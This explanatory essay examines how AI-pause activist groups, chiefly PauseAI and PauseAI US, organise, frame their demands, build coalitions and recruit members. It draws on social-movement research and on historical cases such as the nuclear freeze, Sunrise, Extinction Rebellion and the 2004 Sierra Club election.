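A small paid executive team replaced this group in December 2025. Maxime Fournes, who had worked unpaid for two years, mostly building the French chapter, became chief executive, alongside an organising director and a communications director. A board, which includes Meindertsma, approves the strategy, the annual budget and major structural changes. Experienced volunteers can be invited to join an advisory council. According to PauseAI's organisation page, the council meets monthly, and its members may argue against a plan but must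 respect the executive team's decision. The new team also moved its records from Discord to a database, and now recognises a decision only if someone has written it down.

Members can now find out who decides what, which Freeman thought every group should make possible. She also wanted members to choose the people in charge, but PauseAI's organisation page describes no vote that would let chapters replace the executive team or the board. An unhappy chapter can complain, try to persuade the council or leave.

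### What the centre controls

PauseAI's federation charter, issued on 26 March, sorts its network into three tiers by maturity and accountability (PauseAI, 2026). A local group is an informal gathering that needs approval from its national chapter lead or the organising director before PauseAI will list it or share resources. A chapter has shown that it can run long campaigns and keep a core team together. It gets more support and carries more responsibility for the movement's reputation.

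Every chapter adopts PauseAI's core values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. It can add to these documents but can't contradict them. Presumably a chapter could campaign about jobs as well as extinction, but not oppose a pause.

PauseAI enforces these rules through a brand licence, which lets chapters use its name on certain conditions. If the centre revoked the licence, the chapter would lose the name and logo but keep its members and, if it had its own legal entity, its bank account. It could immediately start again under another name. The threat is therefore stronger against a new group that nobody would notice without the PauseAI name than against a chapter whose leader is already well known.

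Enforcing a licence in court is slow, so PauseAI also wants to own the web domains, social media channels and shared tools that chapters use, which would let it lock a chapter out within minutes. In June 2026 it had not finished arranging this. The delay is unsurprising, since PauseAI's earlier guide had told national groups to set up their own websites and social media accounts. A central system for recording contacts with supporters was also unfinished.

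Local groups pass regional press requests to their national team, which sends important or national ones to the communications director. A co-lead of the German chapter said that difficult policy questions follow the same route, and that politicians in Germany have one designated lobbyist to contact. These arrangements partly settle who may speak for a loose movement, though a journalist on a deadline may not wait for an answer.

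The centre also has influence through funding. It employs the directors of chapters it considers strategically important, and its organising director manages them. Other chapter leads are volunteers or work for their own chapter. PauseAI UK told potential donors that it depended on central money that would last only until mid-2026.

Chapters decide nearly everything else, including which protests to hold, which politicians to meet and how to recruit. The executive team picks the themes of international campaigns after consulting the chapters, which adapt each campaign to local conditions. National chapters do much of the work of building the federation. In Germany, a full-time volunteer travels to a new group's city and helps with its first event. The group then joins a monthly call, and the national chapter steps in if the group's leader leaves.

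Good ideas can spread from chapters too. PauseAI UK built a website where volunteers pick up tasks, and the centre considered offering it to everyone. At a meeting of chapter representatives, an Australian volunteer proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI. Within minutes, someone from another chapter who had worked on climate campaigns warned that companies could use them for greenwashing.

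It is too early to tell whether the new structure works better than the old one. In the first half of 2026, PauseAI ran its first campaign coordinated across 12 national groups. But chapters ran that period's most visible events, including the February march in London, and had largely planned them before the federation existed. PauseAI cautioned that it could not yet show what the new structure adds.

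The June appeal warned that PauseAI's money would run out in October. A large donation was then expected to cover two more months, and the fallback was to return to a volunteer-run structure. The chapters were still active in November. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) reported that the French chapter had called a march from the American embassy to the Chinese one on 14 November, and the British chapter held its London rally a week later, according to Mills. Neither event shows whether the central staff were still being paid, because chapters can hold events without them. A director of PauseAI Australia had said in the summer that its volunteers would carry on even if the global structure stopped for a time. On 25 November, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) still described grassroots groups as very underfunded.

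### Three other designs

PauseAI relies mainly on rules and a licence. Three other groups have each tried something else: Humans in Control, the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and the Sunrise Movement, an American group of young climate activists.

| Organisation | What holds local groups together | What a group needs before it acts |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Founding documents and a revocable licence | Approval to join, then little permission |
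| Humans in Control | Coaching by staff and volunteer leaders | A trained leader |
| Extinction Rebellion | Ten published principles | Agreement with the principles |
| Sunrise Movement | Training in a shared story and strategy | Three people |

Humans in Control uses the "snowflake" model, which comes from Marshall Ganz and became well known through Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign. In a diagram, its teams branch outwards like a snowflake. If five staff each coach six volunteers, and each volunteer leads a team of six, thirty leaders look after 180 people and nobody is responsible for more than six. If those 180 each recruit six more, the organisation gains 1,080 people. But each new layer of leaders takes time to train, and if one of the original thirty quits, 42 people lose their link to the centre.

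PauseAI also wants its organisers to train other organisers, so the two designs overlap. The snowflake model depends more on personal loyalty, which a charter can't supply, and doesn't by itself give volunteers any say over strategy. Humans in Control planned a day of action on 14 November, when volunteers in towns across the United States would give a presentation on AI risks.

Extinction Rebellion, which began in Britain in 2018, gave local groups much more freedom. Anyone who followed its ten principles could act in its name. Its British organisation also introduced a "self-organising system" adapted from holacracy, a management method. Each group has a mandate, a written statement of what it may decide, and splits its work into roles. The person in a role asks for advice from people who know the subject or will be affected, but can decide without their agreement.

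This speeds up routine decisions, but it leaves nobody with clear authority to stop a bad idea. In October 2019 a few Extinction Rebellion activists climbed onto rush-hour trains in London, even though a large majority of members had opposed the action in an internal poll. Furious commuters at Canning Town station dragged one of them off a roof, and afterwards one of the movement's spokesmen wasn't sure the action had been right. The next month the German branch publicly disowned Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the movement, over his remarks about the Holocaust, but journalists continued to call him a co-founder.

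The founders of the Sunrise Movement tried to make it safer to give local groups freedom by deciding more in advance. Momentum, an organisation that trains activists, had taught them to work out a story, a strategy and a structure before they launched in 2017. They called this package the movement's DNA and taught it to newcomers. Any three people could then act in Sunrise's name without permission, though they had to ask for advice. Hundreds of local groups, called hubs, formed after Sunrise held a sit-in at the office of Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi in 2018.

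In *Understanding Sunrise* (2022), an essay in the magazine Convergence, William Lawrence, one of Sunrise's founders, thought the training had helped many people act together quickly, but that members had no good democratic way to change the strategy when it no longer suited the circumstances. National staff made the big decisions, while hubs did much of the work. The strategy stopped fitting in 2020, when the pandemic ended mass gatherings and Bernie Sanders, whom Sunrise had endorsed, lost the Democratic nomination.

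Training also covers only the questions that the people who wrote it foresaw. Sunrise's story about fossil fuel companies gave its volunteers little guidance on Israel. In 2021 its hub in Washington pulled out of a voting rights rally because three Jewish organisations that supported Israel were taking part. The national organisation condemned the hub's statement once it was public, and the hub apologised.

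These cases show that local freedom can go wrong quickly, but a few conspicuous failures in two large movements don't show how often it does. PauseAI's licence would have let a national office punish the hub or the train protesters afterwards, but would not have prevented either episode.

### PauseAI and PauseAI US

PauseAI's most serious quarrel has been with PauseAI US, which its licence may not cover. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US because, after the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, she saw an approach that nobody was trying, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*. The group had three employees in mid-2026. It reports founding more than 50 local groups in 25 states and holding 194 meetings with lawmakers.

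PauseAI and PauseAI US have described their relationship inconsistently. Even after Fournes became chief executive, PauseAI's website listed Elmore under "National Chapters". Transformer likewise counted her group among PauseAI's local organisations. But the June appeal began with a note that PauseAI US was a separate organisation with different leaders and a different approach.

One reader replied that the public would never make this distinction, and that each group would be credited and blamed for what the other did unless one of them changed its name. Press coverage gives this some support. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, profiled groups facing questions after an attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The headline named "Pause AI" and a photograph showed Elmore. The caption identified her group correctly, but a reader could easily miss the two extra letters in its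 name. Both organisations have also held conferences called PauseCon.

Elmore publicly criticises people in AI safety who work for AI companies or, in her view, help make that work respectable. Around September 2026, Fournes emailed volunteers to say that PauseAI no longer endorsed the current leadership of PauseAI US. The email set off a long argument on the forum LessWrong, titled *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*.

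PauseAI believes campaigners should condemn harmful actions but not attack anyone's character. It regards personal attacks as incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence, and thinks a movement can't win by vilifying people it hopes to persuade. Dave Kasten, who works in AI safety, said Elmore had repeatedly attacked him for attending a conference where Anthropic employees were present. He said both organisations had refused his request to oppose such attacks, and that the attacks made it hard for others in the field to work with PauseAI. Another commenter had hesitated to join PauseAI UK, assuming it approved of Elmore's approach. Critics also objected to Elmore's call for AI company employees to face trials like those at Nuremberg, which some took as a threat of retroactive punishment. They feared it would drive away safety researchers whose findings could help the case for a pause.

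Elmore's defenders believe that AI companies are endangering everyone alive. They argue that, if so, people who knowingly help are doing wrong, and a movement should be able to say so. Elmore has written that "There is no 'right' way to deliver this vital critique". In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she had already given up trying to convince effective altruists, a community that supplies many AI safety workers. Alvaro Cuba, who raises money for PauseAI US, said that without such criticism, people who join AI companies would hear almost only praise online. He added that the group's top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional offices. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), an attendee's account of the group's Washington conference, praises this kind of work. Other defenders said that judging character helps people decide whom to trust, and that it made no sense to call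 such judgements a form of violence; one argued that a trial in court is the normal alternative to violence.

The two sides also disagree about whether confrontation works. Elmore's supporters believe it attracts donations and volunteers and makes strong criticism of AI companies more acceptable, while her critics believe it loses the movement allies. Neither side produced figures, and a few people's reasons for joining or staying away can't settle the matter. PauseAI's decision to rule out all criticism of character is also awkward, since people usually judge character by actions. It could have objected only to particular statements.

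In its June appeal, PauseAI called drift from its values "reversible by design", partly because it could revoke a chapter's licence. That applies at most to chapters that have signed one, because a licence is a contract and doesn't bind a separate organisation that never agreed to it. PauseAI can publicly disown PauseAI US, refuse to work with it and stop sending it volunteers. To take away the name, it would need either PauseAI US's consent or a successful trade mark claim. American law bases trade mark rights largely on use within the country, so PauseAI US might have the stronger case there.

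Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, said on LessWrong that in PauseAI's position he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change its name to do so. Another commenter worried that this would reward the conduct PauseAI objected to. A third suggested that a funder could broker a deal for Elmore to give the international organisation the name and start a more openly confrontational group. Agreeing on the name would have been much easier in 2023, when neither organisation had much reputation to protect.

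## How do groups keep one demand when their members have different worries?

PauseAI and PauseAI US both want a pause but fell out over how to argue for it. Many of their supporters differ on the more basic question of why AI worries them. In mid-2026 a director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who joined were much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. This was one person's impression, but Trazzi quoted a similar guess from the blogger Scott Alexander when inviting people to a protest by Stop the AI Race and its allies. Alexander thought about half the participants came from "random anti-data-center-type groups".

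People with different worries can join the same march. Lobbying together is harder, because a parent who wants to keep chatbots away from children and a programmer who fears extinction may want different laws.

### How a movement frames its problem

Sociologists use the word "frame" for a movement's account of what is wrong, who is responsible and what should be done. In *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (2000), Robert Benford and David Snow reviewed some fifteen years of research on frames, much of it their own. They divide framing into a diagnosis, a remedy and a call to act. PauseAI's diagnosis is that companies are racing to build AI that nobody can control. Its remedy is a treaty, and it calls on people to join a chapter or write to a politician.

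Some research suggests that how a group diagnoses a problem limits which remedies its members find reasonable. This is awkward for an AI coalition, because a halt to more capable models would address some worries much more than others.

| Worry | Remedies it suggests | What a pause would do |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No more capable systems until people can control them | Addresses the worry directly |
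| Jobs | Job protection, retraining, a share of the profits | Delays further automation, but employers keep today's models |
| Children's safety | Age limits, liability for chatbot makers | Very little, since the products are already on sale |
| Data centres | Planning refusals, limits on water and power use | Might reduce demand for new sites, though today's models need them too |
| Surveillance | Privacy law, limits on police and employers | Very little, since existing systems already do it |

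Benford found that the more American nuclear disarmament activists stressed how severe and urgent the danger was, the less they felt able to do anything about it. They got round this by talking about duty, which can motivate people who don't expect to win. A campaign against human extinction probably has the same problem.

Benford and Snow describe four ways to link a frame to what people already care about. Frame bridging connects a group with people who hold compatible views but have had no contact with it. West German campaigners against the World Bank did this with peace, ecology, women's and labour groups. Frame amplification stresses a value the audience already holds, such as fairness or self-government. In frame extension, a group takes up issues outside its main purpose because potential supporters care about them. Frame transformation changes how people understand something, such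 as by convincing someone who sees AI as a writing aid that its successors could kill her.

Extending a frame to cover more problems has set off quarrels in several movements about ideological purity, efficiency and which group owned which issue. But it can also bring in more people. After comparing two West German campaigns, Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht proposed that a broader frame can mobilise more kinds of group, provided the problems it covers are plausibly connected.

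Frames are also more persuasive when the speakers are credible and the problem is close to the audience's own experience. Peace groups in the 1980s put former defence insiders such as Daniel Ellsberg on their platforms, and AI campaigners now similarly quote employees of AI companies. Nobody has lived through an extinction, so that risk is harder to relate to people's experience than the noise of a data centre they live beside.

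Much of this theory is easier to apply after the event than before it. Benford and Snow concede that studies of framing contests often come close to saying that the winners had the frames that worked best, and few researchers have examined frames that failed. Cress and Snow's study of fifteen homeless people's organisations is more useful because it compared groups with different results and identified six combinations of conditions that led to success. Clear diagnoses or remedies appeared most consistently, and no other condition appeared in more than three combinations. *The Role of Ideas*, a textbook chapter, explains that blaming "the government" for "homelessness" was too vague, while asking service providers to fix conditions in shelters was specific enough.

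### Frame disputes in the nuclear disarmament movement

Benford also studied what happens when activists disagree about their frame. For *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* (1993), he observed disarmament groups in Austin, Texas, from the inside, interviewed activists and read their documents.

Benford found disputes throughout the nuclear disarmament movement. Activists who agreed that nuclear war was likely disagreed about the cause, blaming the defence industry, capitalism, runaway technology, moral decline, or one or both superpowers. They also disagreed about the remedy. Even activists who agreed on both could argue about what to tell the public, and Benford called these arguments frame resonance disputes. The quarrel between PauseAI and PauseAI US is partly a dispute of this kind.

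Benford concluded that such disputes could both harm and help a movement. Kretschmer reports in *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* that Benford found the worst factionalism among the most radical and most moderate groups, which fell apart when they couldn't resolve their differences. She thinks disagreement can help while a movement is growing, because a group that splits off gives newcomers another way to take part. Disagreement also does less damage in small groups whose members trust one another and have agreed how to make decisions. Benford studied only one city, Austin, and could not observe how its groups would have fared without the disputes.

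What happened to Mobilization for Survival, an American umbrella coalition formed in 1977, is a closer parallel to the Australian director's worry. Kretschmer writes that established peace groups dominated the coalition at first. It then attracted local activists, many of whom cared more about nuclear power stations than about weapons. The newcomers became the majority, won most of the press coverage and pushed the coalition into opposing everything nuclear. The older groups thought the newcomers had no coherent plan.

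A few years later, new supporters of the nuclear freeze, a proposal to stop the arms race where it stood, wanted to campaign on weapons alone. Veteran peace groups argued that weapons were a symptom of a deeper problem. New supporters can therefore narrow a movement's demand as well as widen it.

PauseAI's central organisation sets its public positions, so newcomers can't outvote the founders as they did in Mobilization for Survival, but they can stop coming. The Australian chapter handles its members' different worries by keeping its message to politicians and journalists on extinction. When someone raises data centres, its volunteers try to stick to the facts and return the conversation to extinction.

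### What holds a coalition together

*Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) identifies five things that help coalitions form: existing ties between people in the different groups, suitable organisational structures, compatible beliefs and identities, a favourable political setting, and resources. Regular contact matters more once a coalition exists, because it lets partners build trust.

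Coalition partners don't always have to share the same beliefs. A literature review by the Public Welfare Foundation (2025) suggests that loose coalitions need less shared ideology than coalitions whose members work together constantly. The foundation's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025) adds that "coalitions of convenience", which form around a single issue, suit quick mobilisation better than long-term coordination. A loose coalition can organise a march, but negotiating a bill and deciding which clauses to give up needs much closer agreement.

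### The London march

PauseAI advertised the London march of 28 February 2026 as the first time AI activist groups with different concerns had united. PauseAI's main partner, Pull the Plug, was a few months old. Its founders were Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. Lurken told Transformer that campaigners didn't have to choose between present harms and unlikely but very serious future ones.

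Transformer's reporter often heard marchers mention data centres and water. Three picture-book authors and illustrators feared AI would replace them. One speaker, who had won a class action against Apple, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. PauseAI's Maxime Fournes told the crowd that the people there disagreed about many things but had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down".

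The organisers had agreed on a milder demand than PauseAI's own. They asked the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause, which PauseAI described as a first step towards binding international rules. Kemper similarly observes in *Political Mobilization and the Peace Movement in 1980s U.S. Society* that American peace campaigners were so varied that the minimum they could all agree on was inevitably moderate.

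After the march, participants discussed AI in small groups at an assembly. PauseAI wrote in its June funding appeal that people there who had come because of current harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". A participant who supported both PauseAI and the coalition said this was wrong; they saw no convergence and doubted that anyone had changed their mind. By this account, people sat at tables of about eight and described their concerns, and one person from each table read out a summary. The participant said extinction was on several lists because some people had believed in the risk before they arrived.

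The participant couldn't know what everyone in the room was thinking, but gave a detailed account of the procedure, and PauseAI offered no vote or survey to support its version. The demand for a pause also predated the assembly, so marchers who repeated it may only have taken it from the invitation.

People who wrote about the day reacted to it differently. A volunteer for Extinction Rebellion UK felt that the marchers were asking for a pause and were not against technology. *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* criticised the "doomer" speeches for seeming to hype AI and called them "the worst possible popular front". The participant who disputed PauseAI's account had the opposite complaint, that a PauseAI speaker had not mentioned extinction at all. In Benford's terms these two critics had a frame resonance dispute, and a speech that satisfied one of them would probably have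 annoyed the other.

### Jobs as a way into the subject

PauseAI has also campaigned on jobs to introduce people to the subject, which is an example of frame extension. Jobs are an obvious starting point because many people who have never thought about superintelligence have wondered whether AI could do their work.

The campaign still has to persuade workers who are worried about their jobs to support a pause. An illustrator who has lost commissions to an image generator will not get them back if companies stop training larger models, so she might reasonably prefer a copyright law. The argument for a pause is stronger for someone whose job is safe for now but might not survive the next few generations of AI. The campaign could therefore attract many people who agree that AI threatens jobs but far fewer who want a pause. Counting sign-ups wouldn't distinguish between them, so PauseAI would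 need to know how many of those people later asked a politician for a pause.

### The Freeze AI walkout

Irreplaceable's walkout across the United States on 20 October 2026 used one slogan for all the worries. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* told supporters not to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI profits. It also quoted AI company employees who fear extinction. Outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, KQED saw signs about water and about the power of big technology companies, and heard from an organiser with Stop the AI Race.

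The page listed eighteen partners. Three of them, Humans in Control, Stop the AI Race and Evitable, come from the campaign against AI's extreme risks. Most of the others, including National Nurses United, the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and Food & Water Watch, are known for different causes. Neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US was on the list. The partners cover many issues, but most are progressive groups, which could make it harder to avoid the partisan split that PauseAI US fears.

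Irreplaceable took the word "freeze" from the nuclear campaign and recalled the million people who filled Central Park in June 1982. It writes on its page that Washington and Moscow "stepped back from the brink" afterwards, but doesn't mention that five years passed before they signed a treaty to scrap their intermediate-range missiles.

Campaigners for a nuclear freeze won a statewide vote in California after narrowing their demand. According to *The Role of Ideas*, their first draft of the ballot measure called for a freeze and for moving money from weapons to "human needs". Polls suggested it would lose, so they rewrote it to cover nuclear weapons alone. Other things may have changed between the polls and the vote, but this is a rare case in which campaigners tried both a wide and a narrow version of the same demand.

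### What the Pro-Human AI Declaration can show

An even wider group of organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI. Its more than forty endorsers include organisations that share few other causes: PauseAI, ControlAI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America.

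The endorsers' signatures show that they accept the same wording, but are weak evidence that they agree on policy, because an organisation can endorse a document without ranking its proposals or committing resources to them. A teachers' union and PauseAI could sign the same document and then lobby for different bills. Only three of the endorsers, Public Citizen, UltraViolet and Evitable, were also partners in the Freeze AI walkout seven months later. Some of the others may never have been asked, and some may support a freeze but dislike walkouts. Joint support for a particular bill, backed by staff time, would be much better evidence of agreement.

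### Which messages persuade?

Critics of the AI safety movement have often argued that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Randomly chosen participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Participants remained more worried about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

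This is good news for coalitions like the one in London, since a speaker who warns of extinction probably does not weaken the case made by the speaker before her. But the experiments measured concern immediately after people read a headline, not support for a pause or willingness to march.

Other evidence is less informative about messages. Transformer reported, without giving figures, that Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, and 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for that position, and the poll did not compare arguments for it. Organisers would learn more by giving randomly chosen people one of three reasons to support a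 pause (extinction, jobs or both) and recording who joined.

### A broad coalition or a narrow demand?

Social Change Lab argued for a broad movement in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* It saw AI's opponents, such as Hollywood writers, technology workers and people misidentified by facial recognition, as fighting separately. A movement would have to connect their grievances with insiders' warnings about extinction. Unions and environmental groups also have members, staff and experience that AI safety groups lack. If the safety groups stay away, people angry about data centres will organise without them and may never hear the argument for a pause.

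Supporters of a narrow demand reply that a movement against everything about AI can't tell a politician what to do. It is also more prone to mission drift, a gradual change in its aims from within. A precise demand also attracts some people. The novelist Robin Sloan joined a Stop the AI Race march in July because he admired its single conditional demand. He wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would have skipped a march against the "diffuse" idea that AI is bad.

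PauseAI calls the pause a means of preventing catastrophe, and says a movement can't rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies. It also wants a "broad church" while keeping its distance from general anti-AI feeling, which is difficult at a march where people carry banners calling AI a thief.

The California vote and the study of homeless people's groups are both evidence for making a specific demand, and neither indicates that supporters must share the same reasons for it. It therefore seems better for partners to agree on one narrow demand and keep their own reasons, at least for a march or a petition. This approach is riskier once a government starts to bargain. If Congress protected nurses' jobs and let AI development continue, National Nurses United might have what its members needed, while Stop the AI Race would have nothing it had asked for.

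## How do movements recruit members and turn people away?

Most people join a movement through somebody they already know. In 1980 the sociologists David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson compared accounts of how religious and political groups recruited their members and added their own data. In nearly every group, 60 to 90 per cent of members had joined through a friend, relative or other acquaintance. The exception was Hare Krishna, which mostly recruited strangers in public places. It expected converts to leave their old lives behind, so a recruit's friends were more likely to object than to join.

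Snow and his colleagues thought that a recruit also needed to be free of competing commitments. This condition can conflict with recruitment through social networks. *Patterns Of Movement Recruitment* contrasts students of political movements, who emphasise dense networks through which a whole club or congregation can join at once, with sociologists of religion, who emphasise that people with few ties are freer to join. The network account has more support. According to Walgrave and Wouters (2014), in *The missing link in the diffusion of protest*, scholars now widely think that mobilisation spreads mainly from person to person, though press coverage and organisers' own efforts help.

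### Who went to Mississippi

The best-known evidence comes from Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign that brought volunteers, mostly white students from the North, to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in temporary schools. The work was dangerous, and in June Klansmen murdered three of the campaign's workers.

Doug McAdam compared 720 applicants who went with 241 who withdrew. He had found their application files at the Martin Luther King Jr. Center in Atlanta, according to the French review Contretemps. The files recorded what applicants believed before the summer began, so he didn't have to rely on memories influenced by what happened there. Applicants had also listed people they wanted the organisers to keep informed, which let him work out who knew whom.

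Applicants who went belonged to more organisations than those who withdrew, had done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other participants. It is harder to back out when friends are going. Nearly all the applicants strongly supported civil rights, whether or not they went, and few in either group had a full-time job or a family to keep them at home.

McAdam's study explains who followed through after applying, not who applied. Friends also tend to be alike, so shared traits may explain some of the apparent effect of friendship. In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2021), a field experiment in Hong Kong, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues avoided this problem by paying randomly chosen university students to attend a democracy march in 2017. The payment made students more likely to march again a year later, but only if enough of their classmates had received the same offer.

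AI safety groups already recruit through networks. PauseAI's *National Groups* advises founders to look for people in effective altruism and AI safety groups, go to networking events, and hold a launch event with good speakers and invite journalists. In 2025, PauseAI US advertised for local leaders who knew about AI governance and could give five to ten hours a week. These recruits need little persuading about the risk, but they come from a fairly small circle. If Elmore is right about the temperament of people who understand AI safety, many of them would also rather not protest.

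Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for recruiting more widely, and network research suggests doing this through members' existing contacts. A nurse who joins can bring in other nurses, whom a stranger with a leaflet would struggle to reach. The research also suggests how to involve the tens of thousands of people who reportedly signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign in September. They had already expressed concern, so introducing them to someone in their own town might do more than sending them further evidence about AI.

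### Why make joining harder?

Recruiters usually try to make joining easy, but some groups do the opposite. In *Sacrifice and stigma*, the economist Laurence Iannaccone (1992) explained why churches with strange and demanding rules often had more devoted members than churches that asked for little.

In his model, members of a congregation together produce the singing, company and help in hard times that they enjoy, and these are better when other people put effort in. Someone who comes for the company and never helps therefore makes the church worse for everyone else. The church can't measure each person's devotion, but it can see whether they wear the required clothes or stay away from alcohol.

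A strict rule, such as a ban on drinking, puts off people who would have contributed little, because they would give up more than they expect to gain. It also makes life outside the group less attractive to those who join. A man who may not drink has fewer places to go on Saturday nights, so he spends more of them with the congregation. Iannaccone applied the same reasoning to communes, fraternities and political parties.

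A hypothetical campaign group has 100 possible members, of whom 20 are devoted, 30 steady and 50 casual. When anyone can join, half the people at each meeting do almost nothing, and the steady members lose heart. The group then considers requiring either a weekend of training or a promise to give up every Saturday for six months.

| Requirement | Who joins | Weekly hours from each | Average | Total |
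|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 devoted, 30 steady, 50 casual | 6, 2 and 0.5 | 2.05 | 205 |
| A weekend of training | 20 devoted, 30 steady | 7 and 4 | 5.2 | 260 |
| Every Saturday for six months | 20 devoted | 8 | 8 | 160 |

When the group requires a training weekend, it loses 25 hours of work a week from casual members but gains 80 from everyone else. Requiring members to give up their Saturdays drives away the steady members too. The 20 who remain would each have to work 13 hours a week to match the total under the training requirement, but they work only eight. Average commitment rises with each stricter rule, even though the group ends up doing less work than when it let everyone in. An organiser who looked only at members' dedication would think the strictest rule had worked best.

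The example also depends on the remaining members giving more hours once the group around them improves. If their hours had stayed the same, the training weekend would have cut the total from 205 to 180.

Researchers dispute whether real groups behave this way. Gerald Marwell replied to a later version of Iannaccone's argument with an article called *We Still Don't Know If Strict Churches Are Strong, Much Less Why* (1996). Strict churches may attract people who are already devoted, in which case the rules would not be the cause of their devotion. Michael McBride, who studied the Mormon church, noted that tolerating some free riders helps a church grow, because some of them later become committed.

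In 2003, Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler examined 83 nineteenth-century American communes and found that religious communes lasted longer if they demanded more of their members. They found no such relationship among secular communes, which is the most awkward result for campaigners. One possible reason is that people accept a rule more easily when they believe it is backed by God than when a committee wrote it.

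Campaign groups also differ from churches because they can't limit the benefits of a treaty to their members, the way a church can limit its fellowship. A casual supporter who would be a nuisance at a planning meeting is useful at a march, where she adds as much to the turnout as anyone else. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes similarly think representatives pay more attention to how many people write to them, and how engaged they seem, than to how well they write, and favour tools that let a supporter register concern in a minute. Iannaccone's argument is therefore much more useful for deciding who joins a working team than for deciding who may march.

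### The Sierra Club election of 2004

When members can vote, open membership also carries the risk of entryism, in which people join a group in large numbers to change its policy or leadership from within. The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation with about 750,000 members, faced an entryism attempt in 2004.

The quarrel was over immigration. Some members believed population growth was ruining the American environment and wanted the club to campaign for lower immigration. In 1998 the membership voted about 60 per cent to 40 to stay neutral. Supporters of restriction then sought seats on the board. In 2003 Paul Watson, an anti-whaling campaigner and one of their allies on the board, said publicly that his side held a third of the seats and needed three more directors for control.

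Three outside candidates stood the following year. The best known was Richard Lamm, a former governor of Colorado. Anti-immigration groups with no history in conservation urged their followers to join the club in time to vote.

The club's rules and low turnout made this a sensible plan. Membership cost about $25, and newcomers who joined by the deadline had the same vote as anyone else. Candidates could get onto the ballot by petition, without the nominating committee's approval. Usually only about one member in ten voted, so 20,000 new members voting together would have made up about a fifth of the voters in a normal year.

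The plan was also harder to carry out because members elected only five of the fifteen directors each year. A group starting with no seats would have needed to win at least two elections to gain a majority. Watson's side could hope to win a majority in one election because it had won seats in earlier years.

The ballot papers came with a warning from the club's leaders about outside groups. About 171,000 people voted, well over a fifth of the membership. The five winners all came from the nominating committee's list and each received more than 100,000 votes. Lamm and his two allies got fewer than 20,000 each.

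High turnout protected the club, because the same 20,000 newcomers would have been less than an eighth of the voters. But the leaders had used their position to influence an election in which they had a stake, and some members sued unsuccessfully over the warning. Not everyone on the losing side was an intruder, since two-fifths of those who voted in 1998 had wanted a policy much like Lamm's. A board that treats all organised opposition as a takeover can dismiss real disagreement among its members.

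PauseAI's supporters don't elect its board, so the same tactic can't be used to take it over. A group that wanted elections could keep most of that protection by letting people vote only after a year's membership and electing a third of the board at a time.

### Informants, provocateurs and suspicion

Unlike entryists, who want to win votes, infiltrators may only want to gather information. In a 1974 study of American cases, the sociologist Gary Marx distinguished informants, who pass on what they learn, from provocateurs, who encourage members to commit crimes or quarrel. He noticed that an informant can easily become a provocateur. An agent whose handlers want news of a plot has a reason to start one. Agents can also be excellent members, since they have free time, turn up reliably and volunteer for dull jobs.

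Much fuller evidence has come from Britain, where the government set up the Undercover Policing Inquiry in 2015. Its chairman, the retired judge John Mitting, published his first findings in 2023. They covered the work of the Special Demonstration Squad, a secret unit of the Metropolitan Police, from 1968 to 1982. Officers lived for years under false names, often those of dead children, and reported on activists' private lives as well as their plans. Some deceived women into sexual relationships. Mitting accepted that the squad had helped the police to control demonstrations, but found this did not justify its methods. He thought only three of the groups it infiltrated had been legitimate targets, and that its superiors should have closed it down early.

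One of these officers, who called himself Rick Gibson, rose to a national post in the Troops Out Movement, which wanted British soldiers to leave Northern Ireland. He was caught only when he tried to join Big Flame, a smaller socialist group. Its members looked into his past and found a death certificate for the real Richard Gibson.

Few newcomers deserve this sort of investigation, and fear of spies can damage a movement as much as spies do. In a 1970 memo the FBI recommended more interviews with dissidents, partly to convince them that there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox". Its agents had already used suspicion against William Albertson, a Communist Party official in New York, by planting a forged informant's report in 1964 that appeared to be written by him. The party expelled him, although he was innocent.

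When informants are rare, organisers who try to spot them will mostly suspect honest members. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people join a chapter and one is an informant, and that the organisers would suspect an informant 80 per cent of the time and an honest newcomer only 5 per cent of the time. They would suspect about ten honest people and probably the informant, so more than nine in ten of their suspects would be innocent. Several of these people may leave, and their friends may go with them, which is a serious loss for a movement that recruits through friendship.

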